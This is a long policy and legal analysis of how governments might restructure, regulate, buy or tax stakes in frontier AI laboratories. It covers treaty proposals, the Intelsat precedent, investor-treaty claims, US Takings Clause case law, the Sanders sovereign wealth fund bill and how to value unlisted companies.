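|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | No training above 10^27 operations without the project's approval | Not mentioned | A share of profits for those who invest in the project, and nothing for laboratories it shuts out |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 operations, limits on research, and monitoring of large groups of chips | Not mentioned | Possible purchase of chips, and nothing for lost business |
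| Bostrom | Safety rules set by the host government | A forced merger is one option | A promise not to expropriate, but no terms for a merger |

Under the Forethought draft, the joint project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they built. If the project hired Company B, Company A's laboratory could still sell its existing models and train smaller ones. It would need approval to train a larger one, and inspectors would check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. The laboratory might lose most of its $400 billion value even though nobody had taken any of its shares.

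Under the draft, companies with a market value above $1 trillion could buy non-voting shares in the project and receive part of its profits. Company A could join, but it would be investing its own money and would receive no compensation for what its laboratory had lost. Company B, at $500 billion, would be too small. The draft gives no method for valuing an unlisted company such as OpenAI.

Choosing the laboratory would require two thirds of the votes. The US would hold 52% of the project's shares and the other founding countries 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. If companies bought all of that 23%, those shares would not count in a vote, so the US would hold 52 of the other 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could choose the laboratory alone. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two thirds of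 the founding countries, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Laboratories outside the US would have good reason to insist on it.

The training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues is a thousand times lower, below the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Companies could keep running older models but retrain them only slightly. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. The owners could keep the chips and use them remotely. The plan would also ban or control research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

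Governments could buy chips or subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate. The commentary mentions that the US government could also seize chips if it paid for them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they offer shareholders no compensation. Suppose Company B owns chips worth $30 billion, and investors value the company at $500 billion, of which $350 billion is for its future models. A government that bought the chips would pay $30 billion, and shareholders would bear the $350 billion loss uncompensated.

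Even the income from existing models would be uncertain. Inspectors could require chips to stay off if they could not check how a company was using them. The plan also relied on a judgement that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research. Models have improved greatly since then, so a similar agreement today might have to restrict their use as well as their training.

Bostrom worries more about governments taking too much. He wants the host government, probably the US, to promise not to nationalise AGI companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Ideally, laws and treaties would contain these promises. Companies could also keep model weights and data centres abroad. Several foreign governments could hold digital keys that together would let them switch off American data centres if the US broke these promises.

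Bostrom argues that countries and powerful people who own part of a company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He also points out that nationalisation by the US would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership. But share ownership would spread influence according to wealth, and Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little. Foreign shareholders might also have little say in practice if the founders kept control, as they have at Anthropic.

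These promises would rule out a law like the one on TikTok. They would probably allow an ordinary spin-off, which treats foreign and domestic shareholders alike. Bostrom also considers a version with only one AGI company, in which the government could refuse licences to its competitors or force them to merge with it. Suppose the chosen company is worth $1.5 trillion and has to absorb Company B. If the government values Company B at $500 billion, Company B's owners receive 25% of the merged company, but if it values Company B at $300 billion, they receive less than 17%. A promise not to expropriate would not protect them unless it also covered the valuation.

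More recent proposals by the heads of three laboratories focus on testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared them in July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block the release of a model. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. As Axios summarised them, none of the three proposals would separate laboratories from their parent companies or compensate their owners.

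### Intelsat

Forethought based its draft treaty on Intelsat, an organisation through which governments built a worldwide network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes how the organisation began. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build the network with other countries. Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European states agreed to own the network jointly. Comsat managed it and paid other companies to develop the satellites. The US started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from its partners. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

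Each country chose a telecommunications company, usually a state-owned one, to invest in Intelsat and own part of it. Private satellite companies later complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, according to *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress. Intelsat's own leaders thought decisions among governments took too long, and in 1999 they announced that it would become a private company.

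In the ORBIT Act of March 2000, Congress then set conditions for the change. Intelsat had to privatise by April 2001, give up its privileges and accept a largely independent board. It also had to sell shares to the public, and the U.S. Code required this offering to "substantially dilute" the stake of the telecommunications companies that had owned Intelsat.

Congress could not legislate for the other member states, by then more than 140, but it could control access to American customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave the new company its US licences on condition that it held the public offering. In July 2001 Intelsat moved its satellites and money into a private company, and its former owners received unlisted shares in it.

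The offering kept being postponed, and Congress eventually moved the deadline from October 2001 to June 2005. Via Satellite's *Shark Attack in Space* (2003) reported that opponents cited the delay when they asked the FCC to stop Intelsat from buying satellites from another company, Loral. Inmarsat, a similar organisation that served ships, faced the same requirement. Two private investment firms bought control of it, and it listed only its debt. Via Satellite's *Inmarsat and the ORBIT Act’s IPO Requirement* (2004) explained that Inmarsat then asked the FCC to accept this in place of a share offering.

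In October 2004 the U.S. Congress dropped the requirement for companies that could certify that their former owners' stake had shrunk substantially. Intelsat had already agreed to sell itself to four private investors for about $3 billion in cash. After the sale, an Intelsat official told GAO that the former owners no longer held any shares. The FCC accepted in April 2005 that Intelsat had met the Act's requirements, according to Via Satellite's *FCC Says Intelsat In Compliance With ORBIT Act* (2005), and Congress removed further conditions that July. Intelsat's shares did not trade publicly until 2013.

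The private sale achieved the purpose of the offering, which was to make Intelsat independent of its former owners, and those owners received cash. An AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by limiting what the former parent may own and letting each company choose a sale, a spin-off or a listing. A fixed date for a listing might force a company to sell shares when prices were low.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent for making an unwilling company change its owners, because it had already decided to privatise and most of its owners were state companies. Most people GAO interviewed thought trade agreements and a general move towards privatisation had done more than the ORBIT Act to open foreign satellite markets. No country brought a dispute over the Act, though some people had feared it would conflict with US trade commitments.

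### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign shareholders in an AI company may have rights that domestic shareholders lack. In an investment treaty, two or more states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for any expropriation. Many of these treaties let an investor take the government to an international tribunal without going through the country's own courts. The US has made such promises to South Korea and Singapore, for example, but not to Japan, the United Kingdom or the United Arab Emirates.

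An investor can bring a claim without controlling the company it invested in. The American company CMS owned about 29% of an Argentine gas pipeline business whose income collapsed after Argentina suspended the agreed prices. In 2005 a tribunal awarded CMS $133 million for the fall in the value of its stake.

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations early, after the 2011 Fukushima accident, is a closer parallel to an AI safety law. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought a claim under an energy treaty, while German companies had to rely on German courts. In 2021 Germany settled with all the companies for about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. The settlement also ended claims in the German courts, so it is not clear how much of Vattenfall's payment resulted from its treaty claim.

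Suppose a South Korean fund owns 2% of Company B, worth $10 billion at the headline valuation. If the US ordered only foreign investors to sell within 60 days, and the fund received $7 billion, it could claim the other $3 billion and argue that the order discriminated against foreigners. If the US instead split Company B for everyone, the fund would own 2% of both successors. If these were worth $450 billion together, the fund would have lost $1 billion, but its claim would be much weaker. Under the trade agreement between the two countries, fair, general rules that protect health or safety count as expropriation only in rare cases. The agreement also lets each government decide what its essential security requires, which could defeat even the claim about the forced sale.

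Tribunals have rejected some challenges to health rules. In 2016, Philip Morris lost a claim against Uruguay over the country's rules on cigarette packets. It had also moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company so that it could use a treaty to challenge a similar law in Australia, and a tribunal dismissed that claim in 2015 as an abuse. Announcing a separation plan publicly and early would make it harder for investors in AI companies to restructure their holdings to gain treaty protection.

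States could settle most of these claims when they negotiate the AI agreement. They could agree that a separation under its rules does not count as expropriation, and remove the right to challenge it before a tribunal. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, lets its members block such claims against tobacco controls. In 2020, 23 EU states went further and ended the investment treaties among themselves. They also cancelled the clauses that would have protected existing investments for years after the treaties ended. An AI agreement would need to deal with such clauses too.

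Investors would probably accept a required separation more readily if they were compensated. The agreement could set one formula for compensation and create a single panel to apply it to domestic and foreign owners alike. In 1981, the US and Iran created a tribunal to hear claims from each other's citizens and companies, and set aside $1 billion of Iranian money to pay American claims. A similar fund would assure owners that a government could pay, although the fund would have to be far larger for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

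The agreement would bind only the countries that joined it. If South Korea did not join, its investors would keep their rights under its existing trade agreement with the US, and the US would have to negotiate with South Korea separately or accept the risk of a claim. Treaty promises of the kind Bostrom recommends would increase that risk, because more foreign investors could demand payment if the US later required a laboratory to change owners.

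## When the state must pay the owners

American owners of an AI company cannot bring a treaty claim against their own government, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Congress could therefore take over a whole AI company for almost any public purpose, as long as it paid the owners what the company was worth.

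Most laws that make a business less valuable are ordinary regulation, and the owners get no compensation. If a new safety rule reduced Company B's value by $50 billion, its shareholders would normally bear the entire loss.

### How courts tell regulation from a taking

Until 1922 the Supreme Court generally required payment only if the government had seized property or physically damaged it. It then decided that a regulation could also be a taking if it went "too far". Marien, in *TakeTok*, an analysis of the TikTok law from 2024, traces the tests that courts now use:

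- If the government acquires property, it must pay, however small the property and however good the reason. In 1982 this rule covered a cable television box on the roof of a New York building. In 2015 the Court applied it to raisins, so it protects movable goods as well as land.
- If a regulation leaves land with no economic use at all, the government must pay. The Court has not extended this rule to other property. In 1979 it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, although the ban destroyed most of their value.
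- In other cases, courts weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. This balancing test comes from a 1978 case about Penn Central, a railway company that wanted to build an office tower above its New York station.

Owners usually lose under the balancing test. The Court said in 1992 that even a landowner whose property lost 95% of its value might get no compensation.

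The share of value lost depends on what a court compares the loss with. If a law shut down Company A's $400 billion laboratory, the company would lose 20% of its $2 trillion value, or 100% of the laboratory's. In 2017 the Court told judges to ask whether owners would reasonably expect the law to treat their holdings as one property. A laboratory that had always shared staff and data centres with its parent company would probably count as part of that company.

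Owners' expectations are harder to judge in a young industry. In 2007 a federal appeals court upheld South Carolina's ban on video poker machines, which had been legal there for decades. It reasoned that owners of movable property must expect new rules to affect their business, especially in an industry as controversial as gambling. AI companies have a much shorter history of regulation, but anyone who bought their shares in 2026 could have known that politicians were discussing breakups. Marien argues that courts should not demand close historical precedents before letting governments regulate a new industry.

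### Five measures

| Measure | Test a court would probably apply | Would the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on one line of business | Balancing | Probably not |
| Order to sell within a year | Balancing | Probably not, if there are real buyers |
| Spin-off to existing shareholders | Balancing | Almost certainly not |
| Compulsory transfer of shares to the state | Acquisition | Yes, unless it counts as a tax |
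| Seizure of model weights | Acquisition, if the state keeps or uses them | Probably, but perhaps not if it destroys a dangerous model |

Governments have often banned a business without paying its owners. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld Kansas's ban on making and selling beer. In the 1970s the Nixon administration encouraged a company to build a nuclear plant, and later presidents stopped the project over fears about the spread of nuclear weapons. The company had spent more than $200 million, but an appeals court rejected its claim for compensation in 1988. A ban on cloud companies developing frontier models would also leave Company A with chips, patents and software that it could sell.

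When an owner is ordered to sell a business, the buyer pays for it, so the owner loses only the difference between the sale price and what the business was worth. If Company A had to sell its $400 billion laboratory quickly and got $300 billion, the $100 billion loss would be 5% of the company's value. Marien points out that antitrust orders also make companies choose between selling a business and stopping it.

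Marien assumed that ByteDance would lose the entire value of its American business and still thought that the government owed it nothing. He argued that ByteDance could not reasonably have expected to be left alone when relations with China were so poor. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected TikTok's takings claim in December 2024. It reasoned that ByteDance was free to sell, and that if China blocked a sale, the American law would not have caused the loss. Only the court's reasoning would also apply to an American owner, because Marien's depends on the owner's ties to a rival government. An American company would have a stronger claim if the law allowed only one buyer, such as a public fund, and let that buyer set the price.

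After a spin-off, shareholders still own everything they owned before, now split between two companies. In the 1946 case about utility groups, the Supreme Court rejected North American's claim for compensation even though the company had to give up most of its holdings. Even if separation cut the laboratory's value by a quarter, Company A's shareholders would lose only 5% of the value of their holdings, far too little for a claim to succeed under the balancing test.

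### Seizing or publishing model weights

The Takings Clause protects model weights only if they are property. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright probably does not cover weights, because a mathematical process produces them, and that patents rarely cover them either. Companies therefore protect weights as trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data that the Takings Clause covers trade secrets.

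Whether the government would have to pay depends on what it did with the weights. If it took the only copy and ran the model itself, it would almost certainly owe compensation. The Supreme Court ordered payment after the government took the output of a power plant in the First World War, and again after it seized coal mines in the Second.

A government could also copy the weights and leave the originals with the company. The company could still sell access to its model but would no longer be the only one with the weights. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers for part of the year, because the farms had lost their right to keep people out. The same reasoning could apply to copied weights, although the company's loss would be small if the government only tested the model for dangerous abilities.

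Publishing the weights would destroy the secret. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public. The two judges in the majority disagreed about which test applied, so the decision gives later courts little guidance.

The government might not have to compensate the owners if it destroyed the weights of a dangerous model. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed privately owned oil terminals in the Philippines so that advancing Japanese troops couldn't use them, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners were due no compensation for them. A government would have a good case for not paying if the model were helping people build weapons at the time, but a weaker one if it only feared what the next version might do.

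xAI has made the first serious attempt to use the Takings Clause against an AI law. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that this would reveal trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had relied on what Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted him as calling "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual.

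Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, had doubted before the ruling that a summary would expose much. A company can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. He also described the law as a condition of selling in California, which companies can avoid by leaving the state. That defence is weaker for models released since 2022, which the law also covers, because their developers cannot go back and choose not to release them. xAI's appeal reached a hearing on November 18, 2026, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

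The ruling would not help a government that wanted the weights. xAI failed because it could not identify a secret that the summary would reveal, but a company resisting a demand for its weights could easily do so. Musser recommends that such laws include a way to claim compensation. The Massachusetts law failed partly because it had none, but in the Monsanto case the Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first.

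### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, would combine a forced transfer of shares with a forced separation. It would apply to any company or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from four kinds of business:

- large AI data centres;
- chips, servers and networking equipment for AI;
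- models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year;
- advanced robotics, which includes any commercial machine that uses AI to work partly without human control.

The bill therefore reaches far beyond the AI laboratories. Chip makers such as Nvidia would qualify, and so might a manufacturer of self-driving tractors.

A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, whereas BT needed 19 months for a much simpler change. Company A would have to give up advertising but could keep its laboratory and AI data centres together, so the bill would not end the conflict of interest between them. The bill would also prevent the AI company from being "held by" any entity engaged in a different business. Read literally, that would exclude pension funds and most other investors, so Congress would need to redraft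 the provision.

Each AI company would then have to pay a one-time tax in new shares rather than cash, and its charter could not prevent it from issuing them. A company that paid too little would have to raise the government's stake to 60%.

The shares would go into a fund under a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The President would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve for five years, during which they could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards. The President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal.

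The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. It would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put these aims above the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

Sen. Bernie Sanders said in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public must be able to slow AI down. The commission would hold half the votes in every large laboratory, but the bill forbids it to use them in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct. Pausing all the laboratories at once could well break that rule, so the commission might have to slow each one separately, or Congress would have to add an exception.

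Up to 5% of the fund's average value could go each year to direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders estimated the fund at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American. The source of the cash is unclear. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, and Anthropic has been making large losses. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make the payments. Congress would have to approve sales, spend other money or pay out less.

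Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### Half of the company or a third

A 50% tax paid in new shares could mean two different things. Company B has 5 billion shares. If the tax were half the number of existing shares, the company would issue 2.5 billion new ones, and the government would own a third of the resulting 7.5 billion. If the tax were meant to give the government half of the company, it would have to issue 5 billion new shares, for a total of 10 billion.

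The bill sets the tax so that the Treasury holds 50% of all shares "immediately after" payment, which requires one new share for every existing one. The sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is less precise, describing the tax only as 50% of all outstanding equity. If Company B were still worth $500 billion after the tax, each share would fall from $100 to $50. An investor with 1% of the company would then own 0.5%, and the value of that stake would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. If the government received one-third of the company instead, the investor's stake would be worth $3.3 billion.

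The government would receive new shares in every class, including those with special voting rights. At Anthropic, it would get half of the Class T shares, which elect most of the board, and a second Class F share in addition to the one the founders hold. It could then block any decision that needed a majority of either class, but could not pass one alone.

The levy would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose Company B is still worth $500 billion after the initial tax, half of it in private hands, and wants to raise $50 billion. New investors would need shares worth $50 billion in a company now worth $550 billion, and the government would get the same number free. The existing private owners' stake would fall from $250 billion to $225 billion. That would give Company B a strong reason to borrow instead, because loans do not count as equity. The levy would also apply to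 employees' shares, so when a researcher's 1,000 shares vested, the company would have to issue another 1,000 to the government.

### Tax or taking

Law professor Ilya Somin argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that Sanders's plan is a taking without compensation. Shares are private property, he argued, and seizing half of a business is a taking just as seizing half of a house would be. In his view, calling the seizure a tax makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take anyone's house as a tax payable in land. He also stressed that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as their money.

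Somin was responding to an article by Sanders that appeared before the text of the bill. Under the bill, the company would create new shares and shareholders would keep their existing ones, so the government could argue that it had taken nothing. But the private owners would lose half their claim on profits and half their votes without compensation, so most judges would probably still consider it a taking.

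The form might still decide who can sue. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government rescued the insurer AIG with a loan and received almost 80% of its shares. A large shareholder sued over the dilution, but an appeals court held in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to pursue it. Under Sanders's bill, if a laboratory waited too long to sue, the commission's directors might already hold half its board seats.

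Good precedents support the argument that the levy is a tax. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that ordinary taxes are not takings, even though they take property without compensation. In 1911 it upheld a federal tax on companies' income as an excise, a tax on doing business as a corporation. A tax can also be very high. In 1934 the Court upheld a Washington state tax on margarine that a seller said would destroy its business there. Like an ordinary tax, Sanders's levy would apply to every company above a general threshold and pay for public services.

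However, the Court warned in 1916 that a tax could be so arbitrary that it was really confiscation. A company normally owes tax as a sum of money and chooses how to raise it. Company B would owe 5 billion voting shares whether or not it had made a profit, and could not pay their full value in cash instead. The raisin case is a difficult precedent for Sanders because the Court held that the government's choice of method mattered. The government had demanded part of the crop itself, when it could have limited raisin sales with much the same effect on growers' income. Congress may therefore be able to tax away much of Company B's value but not take control of the company.

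Sanders's levy has another weakness as a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, such as taxes on property, among the states according to population. That would be impractical for a levy on a few dozen companies. The bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, which would avoid the problem, but the amount depends on who owns the company rather than on how much AI business it does.

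Somin's conclusion is therefore more likely to prevail than Sanders's, although no court has considered a levy quite like this one. Congress could improve its chances in court by letting companies pay in cash or by taking nonvoting shares. If the levy were a taking, the government might owe the owners roughly the $7 trillion it had received, about as much as it spends in a year.

### Shares obtained by bargain

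The Trump administration has acquired stakes in companies by negotiation. In August 2025 it received about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid. It got 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price of nearly $25. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

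The Intel agreement also contains a warrant that could discourage a later breakup. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business within five years. Selling or spinning off the factories could therefore dilute Intel's other shareholders.

The government has no claim on U.S. Steel's profits, but it has more control there than at Intel. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a single special share, called a golden share, that lets the President block steps such as closing plants or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Three months later, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

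OpenAI may become the first large AI laboratory to give the US government shares. On June 6, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two sides had not settled any terms. On July 2, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) described early talks on a 5% stake. According to *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal), OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5% to start a fund for the public, and had discussed the idea with officials for more than a year. It is unclear how far the talks have progressed since July.

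At OpenAI's more recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares to provide that 5%, every existing owner's stake, including the OpenAI Foundation's, would shrink by a twentieth. OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to issue most kinds of new voting shares, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware might ask why a charity was giving part of its wealth to the federal government.

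A public fund would also need a legal basis. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says a president cannot create such a fund by executive order, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

### Agreeing under threat

A company that gives up shares voluntarily has no takings claim, so the government has a reason to seek consent. Whether that consent is real depends largely on what happens if the company refuses. Somin thinks government stakes like the one in Intel also raise legal problems but are less obviously unconstitutional than Sanders's bill.

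Suppose the government offers Company B $25 billion for 5% of its shares. If Company B refuses, it is no worse off than before. But if the government responds to a refusal by withholding a grant it has already promised, refusing costs Company B money it was counting on. The pressure is much greater if officials threaten to block Company B's next model or ban the company from federal contracts. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 made such threats believable.

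Courts developed a test for this problem in disputes about building permits. The government may ask for property in return for a permit only if the request relates to the harm the project would cause and is roughly proportional to it. Under that test, a regulator could make Company B pay for safety inspections before approving a model, but it would struggle to justify asking for 5% of the company. But Marien notes that courts have so far applied the test only to land.

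The raisin and Monsanto cases might be more useful to a laboratory. In the raisin case, the government argued that the growers had chosen to sell raisins and could have sold their grapes for wine instead. The Court answered that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. It distinguished the Monsanto case, where permission to sell pesticides counted as a benefit because pesticides are dangerous. Laboratories that describe their own models as potentially catastrophic would find it hard to argue that the models are more like raisins than pesticides.

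Few companies will test these arguments in court. The company's board would normally have to sue, and it may have accepted the bargain to stay on good terms with the government. AIG's board decided not to sue in 2013, although its only alternative to accepting the government's terms in 2008 had been bankruptcy. OpenAI proposed its donation in the same few weeks that Sanders demanded half of every AI company, and it may have seen giving up 5% as a way to avoid something worse.

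### A regulator with shares to lose

A government that owns part of a laboratory loses money when its restrictions lower the laboratory's value. Suppose a regulator orders Company A's former laboratory to spend six months fixing a faulty model, and the delay permanently cuts the laboratory's value from $400 billion to $300 billion. If the government owned half the shares, its stake would fall by $50 billion, and the yearly payout under Sanders's bill would fall by up to $2.5 billion. A 5% stake would fall by $5 billion.

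DeHaven argues that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of a company it partly owns, because it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". But taxation already gives the government an interest in profits. The 21% federal tax on corporate profits resembles a 21% non-voting stake in every profitable company, and it has not stopped the government from regulating them. A 5% stake in OpenAI would add fairly little to that interest.

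The profits tax applies to every laboratory, whereas a stake in only one would give the government a reason to favour it. A government that owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic would gain by steering contracts to OpenAI or by writing rules that suited it. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that the proposal raised questions about such conflicts. Sanders's bill would avoid favouritism among the largest companies by taking half of each, but the government would then have a reason to protect them all from smaller competitors and from any rule that lowered the industry's value.

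The yearly payments could make restraint unpopular with voters too. A family of four receiving $4,000 a year from the fund would lose $1,000 if AI shares fell by a quarter. The commissioners' fixed terms would partly protect them from this pressure, but members of Congress would still face reelection.

Some evidence suggests that governments are lenient towards businesses they own. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. Many of these facilities belonged to local governments that had little money for improvements, so they are only loosely comparable to a rich AI company.

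Government ownership can also make it easier to restrain AI development. A government with half of a laboratory's votes and several directors would learn about a faulty model earlier than an outside regulator, and might be able to block its release without a new law. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that officials in the boardroom would slow innovation, but people who think AI is developing too fast would welcome that. They would find it harder to dismiss Somin's warning, in which he asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want Trump, or a later president like him, to control the AI industry.

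A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel would remove the financial conflict. The government could veto the release of dangerous models but would receive no dividends, so a delay would cost it nothing as a shareholder. Congress could limit the veto to specific safety tests and let the laboratory appeal to a court. Without those limits, a president could use the veto to punish a laboratory that refused to work for the military.

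## Valuing and paying owners without a market price

If a government has to compensate the owners of an unlisted AI laboratory, someone must estimate the laboratory's value and decide how to pay them. A cash payment leaves the government with all the risk of a wrong estimate. Shares or promises of later payment leave some of that risk with the owners, but also give them a continuing interest in what the laboratory does.

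### What a willing buyer would pay

*The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* (Merrill, 2025) describes just compensation as the value of the property the government takes. US courts usually measure this by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither is forced to trade. Compensation depends on what the owner loses, so the government would not pay extra for a laboratory even if controlling it might prevent a disaster.

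The government's plans for a property can change its price before the government pays, and the Supreme Court tries to exclude such changes from compensation. In 1943 it rejected Californian landowners' claim to be paid for a rise in land prices caused by the government's dam project. In 1961 it said that owners should not bear a fall in price caused by the threat of a taking. If investors valued Company B at $392 billion before Congress announced a takeover and at $250 billion afterwards, the government would owe close to $392 billion.

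It is harder to tell whether an earlier regulation was part of the same plan as a later purchase. During the Second World War, the government took a trading company's black pepper and paid the legal maximum price. The company argued that it was owed more because it could have kept the pepper until price controls ended. In 1950 the Supreme Court held that the controlled price was enough. A government that limited AI training for safety reasons and bought a laboratory two years later could offer only what the laboratory was worth under the limit. The owners would argue that the limit had been the first step of the purchase.

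Government spending raises a similar question. In 1949 the Court denied a tugboat's owner compensation for the part of its price that came from the government's own wartime demand for tugs. Some of a laboratory's value might likewise come from military contracts.

When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that government support had ended. The courts upheld this requirement, partly because no company would have bought the bank without that support, according to Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commissioners* (2009). The valuer decided the shares were worth nothing.

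A forced sale at least produces a price, though not always a fair one. In a recent British case, the government ordered investors to sell a broadband company on national security grounds. Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* reports that the Court of Appeal took full compensation to mean fair market value, not the money the owners invested or the profits they had hoped for. According to Casemine, the owners argued that the price in a forced sale should not automatically be treated as fair market value. That argument would be stronger for a $400 billion AI laboratory with only two or three possible buyers.

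### Why a headline valuation misleads

Company B's headline valuation is $500 billion. Suppose it has 1 billion shares, of which 900 million are ordinary and 100 million are preferred shares that investors have just bought for $500 each. In a sale or takeover, the preferred shareholders can either take back their $50 billion before anyone else is paid or convert their shares into ordinary ones and take a tenth of the total.

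Suppose too that Company B will soon be worth either $950 billion (probability 0.4) or $20 billion (probability 0.6).

| | Success (0.4) | Failure (0.6) | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares | $95 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Ordinary shares | $855 billion | Nothing | $342 billion |
| Whole company | $950 billion | $20 billion | $392 billion |

Ignoring interest, the new investors paid a fair price, because the expected value of their shares equals the $50 billion they paid. But an ordinary share is worth only $380, because it pays nothing if the company fails. The headline valuation counts all 900 million ordinary shares at $500 each, so it exceeds the company's value by $108 billion.

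If the government paid $500 for every share, the ordinary shareholders would receive a $108 billion windfall. If it paid everyone the average of $392, the preferred shareholders would lose $10.8 billion. It would therefore have to value each class of shares separately.

In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used a model to estimate the value of each class of share in 135 American companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of the shares from legal filings. Headline valuations were on average 48% above the companies' estimated values, and 14 were more than twice the estimate. An earlier version of the paper lists some of the terms responsible. In 32% of the companies the newest investors ranked ahead of all others, in 24% they could veto a listing at a low price, and in 14% they had a guaranteed return if the company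 listed. In that version, Gornall and Strebulaev also found that ordinary shares were overvalued by 58% and that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The difference was especially large at the payments company Square. Its last private investors paid $15.46 a share in 2014, giving it a headline valuation of about $6 billion. Square promised them extra shares if it went public below $18.56 a share. It listed a year later at $9 a share, which valued the company at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Worse news about the business may explain part of the fall.

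At the average excess of 48%, Company B would be worth $338 billion, but the average is not a reliable guide to any one laboratory. Investors competing to buy into a popular AI company may accept much weaker protection than the investors in the study did, so a valuer would have to read the contracts.

### Estimates from profits, parents and assets

When Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, most of them were unlisted. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986) describes several methods the government's accountants used to value them. Each would be hard to apply to an AI laboratory.

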